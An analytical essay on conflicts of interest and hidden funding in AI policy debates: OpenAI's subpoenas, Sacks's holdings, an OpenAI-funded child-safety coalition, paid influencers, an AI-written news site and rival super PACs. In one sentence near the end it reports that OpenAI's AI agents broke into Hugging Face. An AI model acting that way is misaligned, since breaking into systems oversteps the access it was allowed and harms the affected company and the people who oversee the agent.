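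OpenAI's question to Encode about Musk was reasonable. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit, and a company may want to know whether its opponent is paying for such a brief. Kwon also complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding (Fortune, 2025). It is fair to ask an advocacy group for that disclosure, whatever one thinks of the subpoena.

The rest is harder to defend, because documents about SB 53 have no obvious connection to whether Musk was funding Encode. They could, however, have shown OpenAI whom Encode spoke to while it lobbied for the law. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that he found it "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI look for evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how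 much OpenAI was asking for.

The subpoenas would have given OpenAI's lawyers the donors' names and Johnston's confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, but they would not necessarily have made any of this public.

Answering was also expensive. Calvin said Encode saved thousands or tens of thousands of dollars by finding lawyers who worked for free. Several insurers refused to cover The Midas Project, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Such experiences give groups on any side of the debate a serious reason to keep their donors' names private, though a large company or a billionaire has less to fear than a small donor.

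Kwon denied that OpenAI was trying to intimidate anyone. According to The Decoder, he said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. He also said it "did not oppose SB53" and had only sent comments about making the bill consistent with other standards. Zeff reported that OpenAI's policy staff had lobbied against the bill because they preferred uniform federal rules. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

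### The accusers' own interests

Kwon wrote as an OpenAI executive, so his tie to the company was clear. SB 53's fines could cost OpenAI fairly little. Its restructuring, completed that October, was worth far more, and several of the subpoenaed groups had been trying to stop or change it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later reported that the OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to the business, shared all but one of its board members with the company.

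The New York Times investigated Sacks's holdings and concluded at the end of November 2025 that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government role (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The newspaper counted 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to TheWrap. He held most of them through his venture firm, Craft Ventures.

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had debunked its accusations in detail over five months (Ha, 2025, *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*). His lawyers wrote that he had filed the required financial disclosures and received two ethics letters, one on AI and one on cryptocurrency (The Block, *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*).

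The ethics letters are evidence that Sacks followed the rules, but not that he had no conflict of interest. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* describes them as waivers, issued in March and June 2025, that let him shape policy while keeping stakes in the industries he oversaw. An official with no financial interest in a policy would not need such a waiver. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" because she thought they lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. The White House had reached a different judgement.

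Sacks had sold some holdings, including those in Amazon, Meta and xAI. Laws like SB 53 target companies of that size, so he may have sold the shares that a safety bill could affect most. His more than 400 remaining AI investments are more relevant to other federal policies. The Times argued that he had pushed for looser rules that could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales.

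According to the Times, Sacks's public filings didn't give the value of the investments he kept. The passages Zeff quoted from Sacks's posts about Anthropic don't mention his investments. Most of his readers probably knew he was an investor, but few could have known how many AI companies he and his firm had money in. He also had more power than the professors who wrote against SB 1047, because he helped make federal policy as well as argue about it. For someone with that power, partial divestment and a waiver are a weaker remedy than selling the whole stake or stepping aside.

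### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

Five months after Kwon asked who was funding OpenAI's critics, advocates for children made a similar complaint about OpenAI. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a 2025 California bill on children's use of chatbots, which Newsom vetoed in October. The bill's co-sponsor, Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so OpenAI's support was public from the start.

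In March a new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child-safety groups across the country to endorse similar policies. Neither its messages nor its website mentioned OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarised an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. The Standard found that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition. Nobody has published the amount. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but that sum may include other spending.

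At least two organisations withdrew when they learned who was paying. One unnamed leader said the coalition's organisers were "sending emails that are pretty misleading". Josh Golin of Fairplay had already declined to join because of OpenAI's role, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. Coalition members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the strongest AI child-safety law in the country, as *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reported. They didn't explain in that reply why the emails left out the funder.

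Futurism called the coalition a "front group". The evidence for undisclosed funding is strong, but Common Sense Media, an established advocacy group, wrote the measure, so the proposal was not entirely OpenAI's invention. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined other organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue.

Anyone who searched could easily find OpenAI's role, as they could Fei-Fei Li's company in August 2024. But the coalition was asking organisations to endorse its proposal, whereas Li was asking readers to consider an argument. A group that unknowingly endorses a company's proposal can damage its own reputation, so it has a stronger claim than Li's readers to be told who is behind the request. The standard Kwon applied to Encode would have required OpenAI to name itself in the first email.

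In November 2026 OpenAI announced, this time under its own name, that it would give another gift, $2 million to a scientific network (*Supporting research on AI and children's safety*). The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Those terms guard against unpublished results, which had been a problem in drug research, but they don't prevent a funder from favouring researchers whose work it expects to like.

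### Paid influencers and an automated news site

Two further charges concerned Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) launched in August 2025. Its main donors include a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee planned to "generally align" with Sacks, and its first named target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, according to The Tech Oversight Project.

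It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which opposes state AI rules and wants Congress to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. In spring 2026 Wired found that the nonprofit had paid social media influencers to promote American AI. On 1 April a lifestyle influencer with 1.4 million followers posted in favour of investing in American technology. She marked the post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it. Marketing agencies then offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a summary of Wired's findings, noted that a line naming Build American AI was later added to the April post.

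Wired's evidence came from an employee of one agency and from influencers who had received offers, so it supports the price per video but not a total for the campaign. Viewers could tell from the "advertisement" label that somebody had paid, but the label didn't name the buyer, so they couldn't know that the buyer was campaigning to override state laws.

The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) overstated the evidence in its title. OpenAI told Wired that it had given no money or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI, and the technology company Palantir also denied funding them. Executives can give their own money without involving their company. The charge against Andreessen Horowitz was better supported, since the firm itself had given to Leading the Future. The Tech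 Oversight Project was also an interested party. It had campaigned for the RAISE Act and published a critical report on OpenAI with The Midas Project.

In April 2026 Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, accused Leading the Future of funding The Wire by Acutus, a news site that he found was written by AI and attacked critics of the industry. He wrote in his subtitle that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". Calvin had received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at the site.

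His evidence was a chain of business relationships, which Tom's Hardware described. The president of Novus, a public relations firm, had posted about half of the few links to Acutus on X. Novus listed the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism said that this was "not a smoking gun", and no published document shows a payment.

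Each step in the chain from the site to Leading the Future makes the connection less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, there is an 80% chance that Novus was behind the site. If it was, suppose there is a 50% chance that it was working for Targeted Victory, and if so, a 50% chance that Targeted Victory was working for Leading the Future rather than another client. The chance that all three are true is only 20%. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that nearly all of the site's 94 articles favoured issues and companies that Novus represented, which mainly supports the first step. Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from the site, and it stopped publishing after the story appeared.

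OpenAI had subpoenaed both Johnston and Calvin the year before, so they had reason to suspect the company and to resent it. Readers don't need to trust them to accept their findings about how the site worked, because Johnston drew on its public code and posts, but his claim about who paid warrants more caution.

### The two election networks

The largest undisclosed sums on the side that wants more regulation passed through Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and that critics call a "dark money" group. It supports three super PACs that oppose Leading the Future's candidates. The table uses figures from election filings in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) and figures from Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

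| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | One national approach and lighter regulation | AI safety rules |
| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, a16z and its founders: $125 million in all | Anthropic: $40 million |
| Passed to allied super PACs by autumn 2026 | About $40 million | $24.3 million |
| Does the public know who gave that money? | Yes, from federal filings | Mostly not |
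| Names that appear on the advertisements | Think Big; American Mission | Jobs and Democracy; Defending Our Values |

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action and, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Transformer used that condition to calculate the minimum amount that had come from anonymous donors. By April 2026 the nonprofit had sent $5.5 million to super PACs. None of it could be Anthropic's, so other donors, whom the nonprofit would not name, must have given at least that much. If the condition covers all of Anthropic's $40 million, then by the same reasoning other donors have now given at least $24.3 million.

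Even with the condition, Anthropic's money can indirectly support the election spending. If Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's staff, polling and public education, that frees other donors' money for super PACs, much as Campaign for Accountability had argued about Google's gifts to Stanford. That doesn't show that Anthropic broke its own condition or chose any candidate.

Transformer's founder, Shakeel Hashim, had accused Li of failing to disclose a conflict in 2024. This time the newsletter criticised Public First Action, which wanted stronger AI safety rules, and pointed out that the group lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue. Public First Action said its general policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs and so appears in public filings, told Transformer that using a nonprofit this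 way "seems pretty standard". Other political groups do the same, but that is a poor defence for an organisation that asks companies to be more open than the law now requires.

Some individual donors did appear by name in the filings, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there. Anyone who reads the filings can take their employer into account.

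Leading the Future names all of its donors, so it is more open than its rival about who pays, but gaps remain. Brockman gives personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity, although federal contractors may not spend on elections. The committee also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. That charge concerns what happened to the money after donors gave it. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

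Attack of the Fanboy's *Can a President Control a Super PAC?* reported that the Federal Election Commission could not hold a formal meeting to consider such complaints in September 2026 because only two of its six seats had confirmed members. The allegation was therefore unlikely to be settled before the November election.

None of the advertisements Koltai described from either network mentions AI, and the sponsors' names don't suggest a connection to it. A viewer would have to look up the committee and then its funder to learn that Anthropic supports the organisation behind Defending Our Values, or to trace Think Big to a16z. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in a congressional primary, which he lost in June.

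Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed in March 2026, was even less open. It claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI policies but did not have to name any donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending by June, so the figure may be a goal rather than a budget. Meta was more open, announcing $65 million for two political committees of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Still, voters could not tell from the name of one, the American Technology Excellence Project, that Meta funded it.

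Some watchdogs examined only one side. The advocacy group Demand Progress launched an online tracker of AI money in June 2026 that covered Leading the Future but not Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted both, put the total from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, and called for stronger disclosure rules. It described both Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to shape their own regulation, which is a fair description of their interest even if they want different rules.

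### Who would profit from audits and outside checks

After OpenAI supported the child-safety measure in January 2026, critics asked what the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might gain. The measure included independent audits, and Pirate Wires had raised a similar question in 2024, when it asked whether Dan Hendrycks's company Gray Swan would profit from SB 1047's audits.

Blaze Media's opinion article *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now* argued that audits and other compliance costs protect large companies because smaller ones can't afford them. Sacks had said much the same about Anthropic three months earlier. The argument is sound where every company must pay a similar amount. A $200,000 audit would cost 4% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 million, but 0.002% for one earning $10 billion. A revenue test like SB 53's avoids most of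 this effect.

Gizmodo raised a question about Altman that was closer to the one about Gray Swan. The measure would have required AI companies to estimate or check users' ages, and Altman also heads a company that sells age verification. If other developers bought that service to comply, he could profit from a law his main company was promoting. Hendrycks answered a similar charge by giving up his stake. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo. The size of Altman's possible gain is unknown, and it could be small because companies can build their own systems. In January, OpenAI introduced one that predicts users' ages from how they use ChatGPT.

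Organisations that investigate AI companies also need funding. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, one of which was Redwood Research. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic and pledged any returns to his philanthropic work.

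One could therefore suspect Redwood of being too hard on OpenAI, because Redwood's funder has a link to a competitor, or too soft, because OpenAI had chosen Redwood. Neither tie is evidence that its findings were wrong. An investigator paid by OpenAI would have had a more direct conflict, so a foundation grant may well be better, as long as readers of the findings know about it.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. This dependence probably has little effect on any one investigation, because a single report seldom changes a company's value for long. It could matter more when safety groups decide whether to support a law or a pause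 that would make the companies much less valuable.
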